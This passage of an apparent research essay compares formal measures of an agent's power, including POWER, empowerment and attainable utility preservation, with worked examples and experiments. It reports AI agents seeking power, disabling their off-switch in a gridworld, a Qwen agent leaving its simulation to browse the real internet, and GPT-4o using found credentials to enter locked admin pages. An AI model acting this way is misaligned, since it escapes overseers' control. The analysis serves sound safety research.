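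Wrong beliefs can hurt an agent more than missing ones. Suppose the panel has only its two original buttons, but someone has swapped their labels and the agent trusts the labels. The agent always goes to the worse room, so its average score is the expected minimum of two uniform draws, which is 1/3. An agent locked in a single room averages 1/2, so the misled agent would do better with no choice, even though swapping the labels leaves the panel's POWER at 2/3.

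These examples undermine the inference from "more options" to "more power" for any agent that plans imperfectly, but they don't show that extra options usually hurt. An agent that samples widely enough, or can recognise and skip what it doesn't need, gains from most additions. Whether a particular addition helps depends on how pol changes when the list of actions changes, which the definition doesn't specify because it takes pol as given for one environment. To compare a panel of two buttons with a panel of a hundred, an evaluator needs a rule that produces a pol for each. The learning algorithm in Turner's talk was meant to be that rule.

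### Which policies count as findable

Ben Pace, who was in the audience, thought the proposal relied heavily on attainability. He had no good sense of how to define which solutions a human can find. The same problem arises for AI systems, which may at some point become able to find ways of taking control that they couldn't find before.

Turner suggested starting with an algorithm that is about as intelligent as a human, perhaps on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, and giving it many different reward functions. But a level of intelligence doesn't determine a policy. Universal intelligence averages over environments, so two algorithms with the same score can perform very differently in any one of them, and suboptimal POWER depends on how they perform in the environment where it is measured.

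He also proposed two limits that could stand in for bounded thinking, one on how much history the algorithm gets and one on how long it searches. He said he had no clean answers yet.

A door with a four-digit code illustrates the effect of a time limit. A policy that types the correct code exists, but an agent that doesn't know the code can't select that policy directly. It can instead try all 10,000 codes, which takes less than three hours at one code per second. The agent is therefore certain to open the door if it has three hours, but has only a 0.6% chance if it has one minute. If the evaluator sets the limit by preference alone, the limit is another arbitrary input to suboptimal POWER, along with the goal distribution and the discount rate.

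Often the situation sets the limit. The prisoner has only a few seconds before the soldiers fire, so nobody needs to decide whether a century of research into human neurology would count. Pace's objection is strongest when there is no deadline, such as when we ask how much power a person has over the rest of their life, because that person will learn things nobody can list in advance. The written definition handles such cases badly because it restricts pol to stationary policies, which always respond the same way to the same state. An agent therefore can't use what it learns unless the state includes a record of it. The version in the talk takes the history as an input, so it does allow for learning.

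### Whether a known plan is already power

Rob Miles asked how power could ever change over time. An agent in a box seems to gain power when it gets out, but if it can already think of a good plan for getting out, then in a sense it has that power while still inside.

Turner called this the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs about the future won't expect to gain power, because its present estimate already includes whatever it expects to gain. It will see its power rise or fall only when something surprises it. If escape is too hard for the agent, or the agent believes it is, it would see itself as having a lot more power only after someone let it out.

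Miles's point holds exactly for a very patient agent in a deterministic world. The agent can already reach every ending that it can reach later, so its POWER can never rise as it moves. Seeking power then means only choosing an action that gives up fewer options than some other action would.

An impatient agent can gain POWER by moving. Suppose there are ten places, a box and nine rooms. An agent outside the box can step directly to any of the ten and stay there. An agent inside that knows how to escape has to spend nine more steps in the box and arrives in the room of its choice on the tenth. With γ at 0.9 and independent uniform rewards, its POWER is about 0.66 inside the box and 0.91 outside. The agent therefore already has most of the power inside the box that it will have after escaping, and the difference is due to the delay.

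By the suboptimal measure, an agent without a plan scores 1/2 in the box and 0.91 once someone lets it out, which agrees with Turner's reply. But the agent also scores 1/2 if the box is unlocked and it has never tried the lid. Most people would hesitate to call such an agent powerless, since trying the lid is an obvious thing to do. Giving it a higher score would require pol to include what the agent would find with a little effort, as well as what it already knows, which raises Pace's question again of how much effort to allow.

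### Agents that don't take goals as inputs

In the talk, Filan asked about the form of pol. A learning algorithm is naturally a function of a goal and a history, but an agent that has finished training on an Atari game and is now playing it is the result of such an algorithm. Its neural network may contain a goal, and changing some of the network's weights might change that goal, but the deployed system has no obvious input through which someone could give it a different one.

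If the deployed agent plays the same way whatever reward function an evaluator has in mind, its pol returns the same policy for every goal. Like the random agent, it then earns 1/2 on average in every state under independent uniform rewards. A network that plays superbly therefore gets the same score as one that presses buttons at random.

Turner accepted that the split between an agent and its goal might not be literally true of a person, but he thought it was a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, at least at that early stage. The objection would matter to anyone who wanted to calculate the measure for a real agent, because they would have to work out what the agent's algorithm is and what it would mean to change its goal.

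The abstraction is more plausible for people than for a frozen network. A person asked for the quickest way to the station and then the cheapest will plan differently each time. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* applies the idea to humans, with a metric of power that considers a wide variety of possible goals and accounts for people's bounded rationality and social norms. The metric is meant to give AI agents an objective that makes them empower people. Something like suboptimal POWER is the natural choice for this purpose, because an assistant that protected only people's optimal POWER could leave them with options they would never find.

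For trained systems, the function could instead be the whole training process, which takes an engineer's reward function and produces a policy. The trained agent then doesn't need to contain a goal, and the reward doesn't need to become its goal. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later said that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* makes the mistake of treating reward as the thing the agent tries to maximise, and makes it "super strongly". The drawback of using the training process is that the score measures what the engineers could get by training an agent for each goal, so we learn little from it about the agent they did train.

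### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, take this view of training and ask how much of the earlier theory survives without optimal agents. Their answer depends on *retargetability*. A decision procedure has a setting that steers it, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement of the setting always turns a preference for the first set into a preference for the second. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then among the rearranged versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour the second set as favour the first.

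The example is Pac-Man with three final outcomes: being eaten by the ghost now, or surviving to reach a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. For each procedure, the table counts the assignments under which it is more likely to survive than to die, and those under which it is more likely to die. The last column gives the procedure's average utility.

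| Procedure | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Picks the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually picks better outcomes (Boltzmann) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9.97 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The Boltzmann procedure chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. All five procedures satisfy the theorem, including the one that always chooses the outcome with the lowest utility. The tendency to survive arises because the agent survives in two of the outcomes and not in the third, and any procedure that responds only to the utilities will show it. The paper proves similar results for agents that sample a few outcomes and take the best, and for a simple learner that estimates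 the rewards of its actions by trial and error.

The 2022 paper relaxes the assumption that the agent chooses optimally, but it keeps the definition of power. Turner and Tadepalli still say that a policy seeks power when it moves to states with high average optimal value, so a state's score assumes perfect planning from there on, even if the agent plans imperfectly. In the first two rows of the table, the agent that picks the best outcome and the agent that picks the worst have the same tendency to survive, and survival gives them the same POWER, but only the first can do anything useful with it.

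The theorem also requires one side to have a larger set of outcomes and the procedure to be retargetable over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with retargeting over single actions. At the start of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. If four led to death, a procedure that responded only to each action's immediate appeal would tend to get the player killed. They similarly distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Having more destinations benefits only a driver who can reach any of them.

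Retargetability depends on the agent's ability as well as on the outcomes available in the environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are rare, and the learning algorithm DQN never trains an agent that leaves the first room. Engineers can't change this by attaching rewards to items in other rooms, because rewards the agent never encounters can't affect what it learns. DQN therefore can't be retargeted to outcomes outside the first room, however many there are.

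But if an algorithm can also explore three neighbouring rooms and it trains an agent to stay in the first room with a key, the reward must value keys above swords. Swapping those two values then sends the agent out for a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, because they can discover more outcomes and remember how to reach them. They also don't see how to apply their main theorem to partially observed worlds with infinitely many states.

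In the environment with the two rare actions, the partly informed agent is retargetable towards the left, the state with less POWER, a result the paper's title doesn't suggest. The agent can be steered to A or B on the left but only to E on the right. Whenever it prefers E, swapping E's reward with A's or B's sends it left. It goes left for two-thirds of goals. If it learns how to reach C and D, it can find more endings on the right than on the left, and its tendency reverses.

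## Limited knowledge and limited search in empowerment

Empowerment contains no goals for a function like pol to work on, so an agent's limits must enter its formula elsewhere. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the measure as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism. An option can be visible in this sense even if the organism has never discovered it.

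Calculating empowerment requires a channel from actions to sensor readings, a set of plans to send through it, and a probability distribution over those plans. An evaluator can adjust each to reflect what a particular agent knows or does.

### The agent's model of the world

The channel is a property of the world and the agent's body, but an agent can calculate its own empowerment only from its beliefs about the channel. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish the agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate of it, which a poor world model can skew.

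Suppose a robot must leave a room through one of four doors, two of which lead to the same place, so it can reach three other rooms in one step. If it can sense which room it is in, its actual empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot that believes the doors lead to four different rooms will estimate 2 bits, and one that believes they all open into a single hall will estimate 0. An agent's estimate of its empowerment can therefore be too high or too low, whereas suboptimal POWER can never exceed POWER.

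The actual figure describes the situation, and it is the same for both robots. Each robot's estimate describes what that robot believes. The estimate can help predict the behaviour of a robot that uses it to choose actions, but it doesn't measure what the robot can do, because the overconfident robot still can't reach a fourth room. Comparing two agents' estimates may show only which agent is more optimistic.

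It isn't clear that an agent seeking empowerment would correct a bad model. Salge and colleagues write that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to explore, even if it knows little about its environment. Others have speculated that an agent must model the world accurately to control it, so seeking control should also lead it to learn. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested this in small grid worlds that give a reward only when the agent completes a task. One agent also received an internal reward when knowing its latest action made its next sensor reading easier to predict, a rough stand-in for empowerment. Another received an internal reward for novel readings, and a baseline agent received none.

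In a task with three connected rooms, the baseline needed an average of 6.7 million time steps to succeed, while the empowerment-inspired agent needed 670,000 and the novelty-seeking agent 330,000. These averages count runs that never succeeded as ten million steps. In a task with a locked door, the three agents didn't differ significantly. In a task with a key at one end of a corridor and a locked door at the other, the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest, at 210,000 steps, compared with 250,000 for the baseline and 280,000 for the novelty-seeking agent. So seeking control can lead an agent to explore, but how much this helps depends on the task.

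### Not knowing the present state

An agent can know exactly how the world works and still be unsure what state it is in. Salge and colleagues handle this with *context-dependent empowerment*. A context is whatever the agent can tell about its present state from its memory and sensors, such as being somewhere north of a landmark. The agent's channel is then an average over all the states that fit the context:

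Context-dependent empowerment = the average, over contexts, of the maximum mutual information between A and O that is possible in that context

Suppose an electrician has wired a lamp so that "up" turns it either on or off, with equal probability. Someone who knows the wiring has 1 bit of empowerment in either case. For someone who doesn't, each switch setting gives an even chance of light, so the setting carries no information about the lamp and the estimated empowerment is 0 bits. If the electrician left a note about the wiring that is right nine times in ten, the estimate for someone who has read it is about 0.53 bits.

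Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with a proof that average empowerment is always lowest for an agent that knows nothing about the present state and highest for one that knows it exactly. But the result concerns only averages. Suppose the wiring is normal and the bulb is dead one time in ten. Someone who doesn't know whether the bulb works will estimate their empowerment at about 0.76 bits, which is less than the true average of 0.9 bits but 0.76 bits too high when the bulb is dead.

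Context-dependent empowerment fails the replacement test, since a better-informed agent in the same place gets a higher score. It accounts for limits on what the agent knows but still assumes that the agent uses its knowledge perfectly. It also requires a probability for each state the world might be in, so an evaluator can compare two agents only by scoring both against the same probabilities. The person with the lamp could remedy their ignorance by flipping the switch once and looking, but whether the score allows for this depends on what counts as a plan.

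### Plans that respond to what happens

In the original, *open-loop* form of empowerment, the agent commits to its actions in advance, while in Capdepuy's *closed-loop* version it can react along the way. Suppose the person with the unknown wiring has two moves, and only the final state of the lamp counts. If they choose both moves in advance, their empowerment is 0 bits, as before. If they can watch what the first move does, they will know the wiring in time to use the second to leave the lamp on or off as they like, so their empowerment is 1 bit.

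Salge and colleagues mainly consider the open-loop form, because it lets them treat a whole sequence of actions as a single action. They expected that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also starts from the open-loop definition. When the agent knows its state and the outcome of every action is certain, leaving out feedback loses nothing, because the agent already knows what it would see.

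When outcomes are uncertain, the loss can be large. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built a world in which a safe corridor leads to a dangerous open square with a floor like a chessboard. On one colour the agent can move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sends it to a trap from which it rarely escapes. Even a permitted move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was.

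An agent that watches its position can cross the square safely, but one following a fixed plan ends up in the trap after its first failed move, because its next action will be wrong for the cell it is still on. If one permitted move in ten failed, a plan of six moves would avoid the trap only 59% of the time, and a plan of twenty moves only 14%. Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for plans of one to six steps and found that it was low inside the square and fell as plans got longer, so an agent seeking open-loop empowerment would stay in the corridor. With closed-loop plans, empowerment in the square grows quadratically with the plan's length, and an agent would prefer the middle of the square.

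They also trained both kinds of agent in ordinary grids where the environment pushes the agent in a random direction after each step. The table gives the approximate number of places each agent could reliably reach.

| Environment | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, 6 squares wide | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open floor, 10 squares wide | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 9 squares wide | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
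| Four rooms, 25 squares wide | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These agents had to learn their plans, so some of the gap may come from differences in how well they learned. The dangerous square is stronger evidence against the open-loop form, because the open-loop figures there are exact and the ranking of places reverses. Gregor and colleagues compare an open-loop agent to someone who decides every step of a walk through a city before setting out, and who would almost certainly be run over.

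The open-loop form is a poor model of a bounded planner. It assumes that the agent can't observe anything while it acts but has compared every possible action sequence and found the best mix, and few real agents fit both assumptions.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* limits the planner more flexibly, by taking the maximum over a chosen set of agents, Λ. The set can contain every possible agent, or only those that commit to their actions in advance. An evaluator could also restrict it to the policies that a neural network of a certain size can compute. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) accordingly calls Λ an agent architecture.

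The score then describes what a situation offers to agents of a certain kind. It is the same for a trained network and an untrained one of the same design, so it still doesn't describe any individual agent. The evaluator must also justify the choice of Λ. If two evaluators choose sets that merely overlap, their scores aren't comparable. The order is certain only when one set contains the other, because enlarging Λ can't lower the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore call their closed-loop form, which includes every open-loop plan, the most generous choice.

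### A limited stock of plans

The maze agent has 3,125 possible five-step plans and more than 30 billion fifteen-step plans. Standard empowerment assumes that the agent can explore them all. In *Impoverished empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2011) thought this assumption might be too strong for living things, and limited the number of action sequences an agent can keep.

Anthony and colleagues place an agent in a grid with walls, where it can move in four directions. The agent first examines every short sequence of moves, which they treat as its working memory, and then keeps only a few in long-term memory. It chooses them by grouping sequences with similar outcomes and keeping the most representative one from each group.

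In one example, the agent has 64 sequences of three steps, which lead to 16 different places. If it can keep only 16 sequences, it keeps one for each place and loses no empowerment. If it can keep only 12, it drops the four places that the most sequences lead to. When Anthony and colleagues let it keep only 4 of its 4,096 sequences of six steps, it kept ones whose end points no other sequence reaches.

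These choices changed when each action had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. The agent then favoured destinations that were far apart, so that a random action during one plan wouldn't take it to another plan's destination. Some of the plans it kept included pushing against a wall on the way through a doorway.

Keeping only a few plans also lets the agent look further ahead. Anthony and colleagues kept 16 five-step sequences, extended each by five steps, cut the results back to 16, then extended and cut them again. This produced fifteen-step plans by searching 33,792 sequences, whereas a full search would have covered about a billion. The plans reached the furthest points in all four directions and more than half of the eight next corners.

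The limit makes empowerment less useful for distinguishing places. The maze's open floor scored 5.9 bits and the end of its corridor 2.6, but an agent that can keep only four plans has 2 bits in both places, because each offers at least four destinations. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that they stopped using empowerment to measure how desirable a state is and used it to select useful behaviour instead.

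This agent's score still describes the situation despite its limited memory, because the method keeps the best possible selection of plans. Any two agents with room for 16 plans get the same score in the same place, and adding an action can't lower that score. Neither is true of an agent that keeps whatever plans it happens to find, like the one that tested two buttons on a panel of a hundred.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) limits the stock of action sequences by a budget instead of memory. Each action uses up part of the budget, and "feasible empowerment" is the capacity over only the sequences that stay within it. If the maze agent's budget covers only two moves in its five steps, then from the middle of the open floor it can reach 13 squares instead of 61, and its empowerment is about 3.7 bits instead of 5.9. Whether this describes the situation or the agent depends on what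 the budget represents. A half-empty battery is part of a robot's circumstances, but a budget of computing time for planning would be a limit on its capability.

An evaluator can also shorten the list of plans just to save computation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses sparse sampling to estimate empowerment because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Only one of the maze agent's 3,125 sequences leads to the square five steps due north, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 3% chance of including it. Leaving it out would be an error in the evaluator's calculation, and would reflect a limit of the agent only if the agent itself planned from such a sample.

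Gregor and colleagues let the agent learn its stock of plans. They argue that an agent gains nothing from a possibility it can't learn to use, so their score covers the options that the agent "knows how to use". Each option is a policy with its own stopping rule. A second learned function predicts which option the agent was following from where it ended up. The more accurate the predictions, the more distinct outcomes the agent can bring about on purpose.

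In a six-by-six grid with three movable blocks, this score rose during training as the agent learned first to reach different squares and later that it could push the blocks. Its final score averaged about 10.2 bits, equivalent to some 1,200 distinct outcomes within 15 steps. The grid and the controls stayed the same throughout, so the increase reflects a change in the agent. In another environment, where actions changed the classes of two handwritten digits, training raised the score to the equivalent of 99.5 outcomes out of a possible 100, so the agent's own score almost matched the situation's.

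A drawback is that the score also depends on the learning algorithm. The guessing function gives only a lower bound, so a low score may mean that the agent has few options or that the guessing function is inaccurate. Gregor and colleagues also recommend that agents aim for the states where they expect to have the most control after learning, rather than the states where they have the most control now. This raises Pace's question about POWER again, because someone has to decide how much future learning to count.

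### The agent's own behaviour

The remaining way a particular agent can affect the measure is through the probability distribution over its actions. The lamp's capacity of 1 bit is based on the switch being equally likely to be up or down. If the evaluator uses a person's actual habits instead, the figure drops to about 0.81 bits for someone who chooses "up" three times in four, and to 0 for someone who always chooses it.

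Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply this idea to AI systems that act by reading and writing text. Their measure is called *effective empowerment*:

Effective empowerment = the average, over the states the agent visits, of the mutual information between its action there and a later state

A discount rate sets how far ahead the later state tends to be. The policy determines which states the agent visits, how its actions vary there, and what it does afterwards. Song and colleagues hypothesise that this score is a proxy for general capability, and hope evaluators could use it without writing tasks and defining success for each.

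This is an odd measure of skill, because an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores 0, however good the action is. The experiments avoid this problem by giving agents many different goals. In a grid, for example, the agent has to reach a randomly chosen square, so it leaves the same position in different directions at different times. These goals affect the data, although the formula doesn't refer to them. The three researchers also adapt an argument from Myers and colleagues that effective empowerment tracks average reward. That argument assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed over states, so it too depends on a distribution of goals.

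The score also doesn't measure whether the agent gets what it wants. The misled agent at the panel with swapped labels always goes to the worse room, but its choice of button determines the room just as reliably as a well-informed agent's does, so both have 1 bit of effective empowerment if each goes to the two rooms equally often. The misled agent's suboptimal POWER is 1/3, and the well-informed agent's is 2/3. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this for a related quantity, the information that a person's behaviour reveals about their goal. Rewiring the controls so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome doesn't change that information.

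Estimating the score from text is difficult because two sentences can describe the same state in different words, and a method that counts states would treat them as different. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. It then learns to distinguish what happened later in a run from events in other runs, once given the agent's action and once without it. The difference between the two results is the estimate. In two games where Song and colleagues could also calculate the score directly, the estimates and the direct values had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order.

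The games were a grid world with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The agent's score depended on its situation. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes aside scored higher still. The researchers then changed the agent while keeping the rules the same.

- In the grid world, removing the instruction to reason in writing before acting cut the score from 0.19 bits to 0.01.
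- In the Tower of Hanoi, the same change cut it from 0.29 bits to 0.09.
- Letting the agent see its previous three steps, instead of none, raised its Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 bits to 0.4.
- Larger versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, scored higher than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma-3 or Llama 3.2.

Every possible move was still available after each of these changes, so the differences describe the agent, including its prompt and memory. Average reward rose and fell with the score. Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum score the games allowed. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' scores fell further below this maximum, and their rewards fell too.

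Results were more mixed in WebArena, a set of simulated websites on which agents carry out tasks. The team compared four models from 2024 and 2025, since replaced by newer ones. Score and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but no clear relationship on the shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of states visited, reached at most 0.16. The lower overall correlation suggests that the score can rank agents within one environment but is much less reliable for comparing agents across environments.

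The score can mislead even within one environment. On the simulated Reddit site, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 5%, yet both scored about 0.4 bits. A Qwen model scored well there partly because it left the simulation in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet. In a customer service test for a shop, where all the models failed almost every task, the smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands, which produced a wide variety of error messages. Song and colleagues conclude that the score measures what an agent does to its environment, whether or not this helps with the task.

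An evaluator can miss an affordance that the agent doesn't use. In one experiment, researchers locked the administration pages of a simulated shop and left the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its score for typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. (The score approximates mutual information, which can't be negative, although the approximation can.) GPT-4o-mini never logged in during 182 attempts, although the same login details were available to it. An evaluator with only GPT-4o-mini's records would have no evidence that the password opened anything.

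## Attainable utility: whose ability is being measured

An agent that estimates its own abilities as it learns can't count an option it has never found. This problem affects *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which makes an agent cautious by penalising changes in its attainable utility. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty with optimal values, but their agents calculate it from learned values.

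### How the penalty works

Designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it later, but the correction is useless if the agent has already broken something the correct goal requires. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent a reason to keep its ability to pursue other goals, in the hope that the correct goal is among those it can still pursue.

1. The designer writes a main reward function, R, which may be flawed.
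2. The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one.
3. For each auxiliary function, the agent works out its attainable utility after an action, assuming that it takes the action now and then pursues only that goal.
4. It does the same for doing nothing, takes the size of the difference, and adds up these differences over all the auxiliary functions. The total is the penalty.
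5. It divides the penalty by a scaling term, multiplies the result by a weight, λ, and subtracts it from the main reward.

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The scaling term is usually the agent's total attainable utility for the auxiliary functions after doing nothing. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 would leave the goals unchanged but make the penalty 100 times as large, and dividing by the scaling term cancels this increase. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how flawed the main reward might be.

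Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the far side of a room, and a vase stands in its way. Walking straight through takes one step and smashes the vase, while walking around it takes two. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step at which the vase is whole, and the other gives 1 for every step at which the robot is on the far side. With γ = 0.9, the attainable utilities are as follows.

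| Action | "Keep the vase whole" | "Be on the far side" | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk straight through | 1 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.55 |
| First step of the detour | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second step of the detour | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

If the robot does nothing, the value for being on the far side is still 8.1, because the robot could walk through the vase on its next step. The values in each column are for a robot that pursues only that column's goal.

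Without a penalty, the straight route is worth 1 and the detour 0.9, so the robot smashes the vase. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the straight route is worth about 0.63 and the detour 0.87. The robot takes the detour for any λ between about 0.2 and 20. It smashes the vase at lower values and never crosses the room at higher ones.

One of these auxiliary goals involves the vase, which makes the problem easy. Turner and colleagues used randomly generated goals instead. In the example, the robot can be in three places and the vase can be whole or broken, so there are six states. If a goal assigns each state an independent, uniformly random reward, the vase is whole in the best state half of the time. When it is, breaking the vase lowers a very patient robot's attainable utility for that goal. With five random goals, there is only a 1 in 32 chance that breaking the vase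 lowers attainable utility for none of them.

### Optimal values and learned ones

When computed with optimal values, the penalty passes the replacement test. It is the same for a clumsy robot and a skilful one, so it reflects what the environment makes possible.

An appendix to the 2020 follow-up paper proves a result of this kind about reversible actions. Suppose an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its attainable utility for any goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the difference is at most 1, while attainable utility can be as high as 10. Actions that are easy to undo therefore carry small penalties, whatever the auxiliary goals.

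An agent that has to learn its attainable utilities has no such guarantee. A robot that has never touched the vase may believe walking through it does no harm. It will estimate a penalty of 0.05 for the straight route instead of 0.55, expect an AUP reward of 0.97, and smash the vase. Another robot may know how to start the detour but not how to get back, so it will estimate a large loss from a step it could easily undo.

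*Conservative Agency* proves that the two versions agree in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. Under that condition, the estimates of the standard algorithm Q-learning converge to the optimal values with probability 1, and the penalty converges too. This result is for small worlds and unlimited practice. After any finite amount of practice, the learned penalty depends partly on what the agent has tried.

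### The 2019 gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids in which the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. In each run, a learning agent spent 6,000 episodes estimating how well it could achieve each of 30 random auxiliary goals, acting at random for the first 4,000. The researchers also tested planning agents, which had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. Beyond those nine steps, the planners used the learner's estimates of attainable utility, so their penalties depended on both the perfect model and what the learner had learned.

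The full AUP agent, one of these planners, got the best outcome on all five levels. The table shows which of the other agents failed.

| Level | What the agent should avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Learner without a penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Learner without a penalty |
| Correction | Disabling its own off-switch | Learner without a penalty; AUP learner; AUP against the starting state; AUP for decreases only; relative reachability |
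| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | AUP against never having acted; relative reachability |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP against the starting state |

Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states. The full version of AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, while other variants compare it with the starting state or with a world in which the agent had never acted.

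In the Offset level, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken if the agent had never acted. An agent that is compared with that outcome is penalized for as long as the rescued vase is whole, so it collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt.

The Correction level shows why AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that will soon be shut down can do almost nothing for any goal, so disabling the off-switch raises its attainable utilities. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling it.

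The AUP learner failed the Correction level because its penalty is defined by comparing an action with doing nothing for one step. The learner had two steps in which to disable the switch, so after one idle step it could still disable it, and an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal would do so. In a simplified calculation with a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. A comparison with being shut down would make it 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiments' γ of 0.996. The planners avoided this mistake by comparing nine steps of consequences.

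Some results reflected the learner's experience. In the Options level, the AUP learner did best with γ near 0.996 and worse as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values then took more data to learn. Another result came from the game's rules, which ended the episode when the agent reached the goal. This cut every attainable utility to 0 because the agent lost its own options, although nobody else lost anything. The penalty therefore equalled the scaling term and the AUP reward was 1 − λ, so the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

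### SafeLife

These grids had a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Wainwright and Eckersley said that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) took up that problem.

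The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells and had no instructions about fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measured how much the final green cells differed from what they would have been without the agent. Random reward functions over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network spent a million steps learning the attainable utility of that reward. The researchers then froze it and trained the agent with the AUP penalty, slowly raising λ.

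They compared the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the main reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with random growth | 39% | 111% |

The agents took these tests in their training environments. In a separate test on the easiest task, the researchers varied the number of training environments, up to a new one for every episode. Even the worst AUP setting led to fewer side effects than PPO at every number of environments. A cruder penalty for any change from the initial state led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, but the agent trained with it earned less reward and usually earned none in the world with random growth.

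The paper calls the learned values "a stand-in" for the optimal ones. PPO estimates the value of its current policy, so the frozen network's estimates were roughly the values of a policy that one learner had found after a million steps. They are closer to the quantity in suboptimal POWER than to optimal value. Auxiliary rewards built from several numbers instead of one were harder to learn and tended to go with more side effects. The researchers suggest this was probably because the agent's estimates were poor.

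Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in 2019, but here four or eight worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers. Errors in learning are a plausible explanation, since optimal values for more goals should show more fully which options an action removes, but the experiments don't establish that cause. The researchers also warn that an agent may affect distant parts of the world in ways that its learned values don't reflect.

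*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limitations of AUP. It requires the optimal values of the auxiliary goals, it offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and it provides no guarantee about how often the agent will do something harmful. SafeLife illustrates the difficulty of choosing λ, since the agent stopped moving when λ was too large.

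The replacement still compares each proposed action with a cautious default, but it swaps attainable utilities for any scores the overseers choose, such as a smaller language model's ratings of the actions. The penalty's weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after an acceptable one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at or below a chosen target. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the rates came close to their targets. This addresses all three limitations, but the penalty now measures how differently the overseers rate the proposed action and the default, rather than anyone's ability.

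### The robot's ability and its owner's

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Filan raised a different question about whose ability AUP measures. If a robot breaks his vase, that seems wrong because he can no longer put it on his table, not because the robot has lost options involving the vase.

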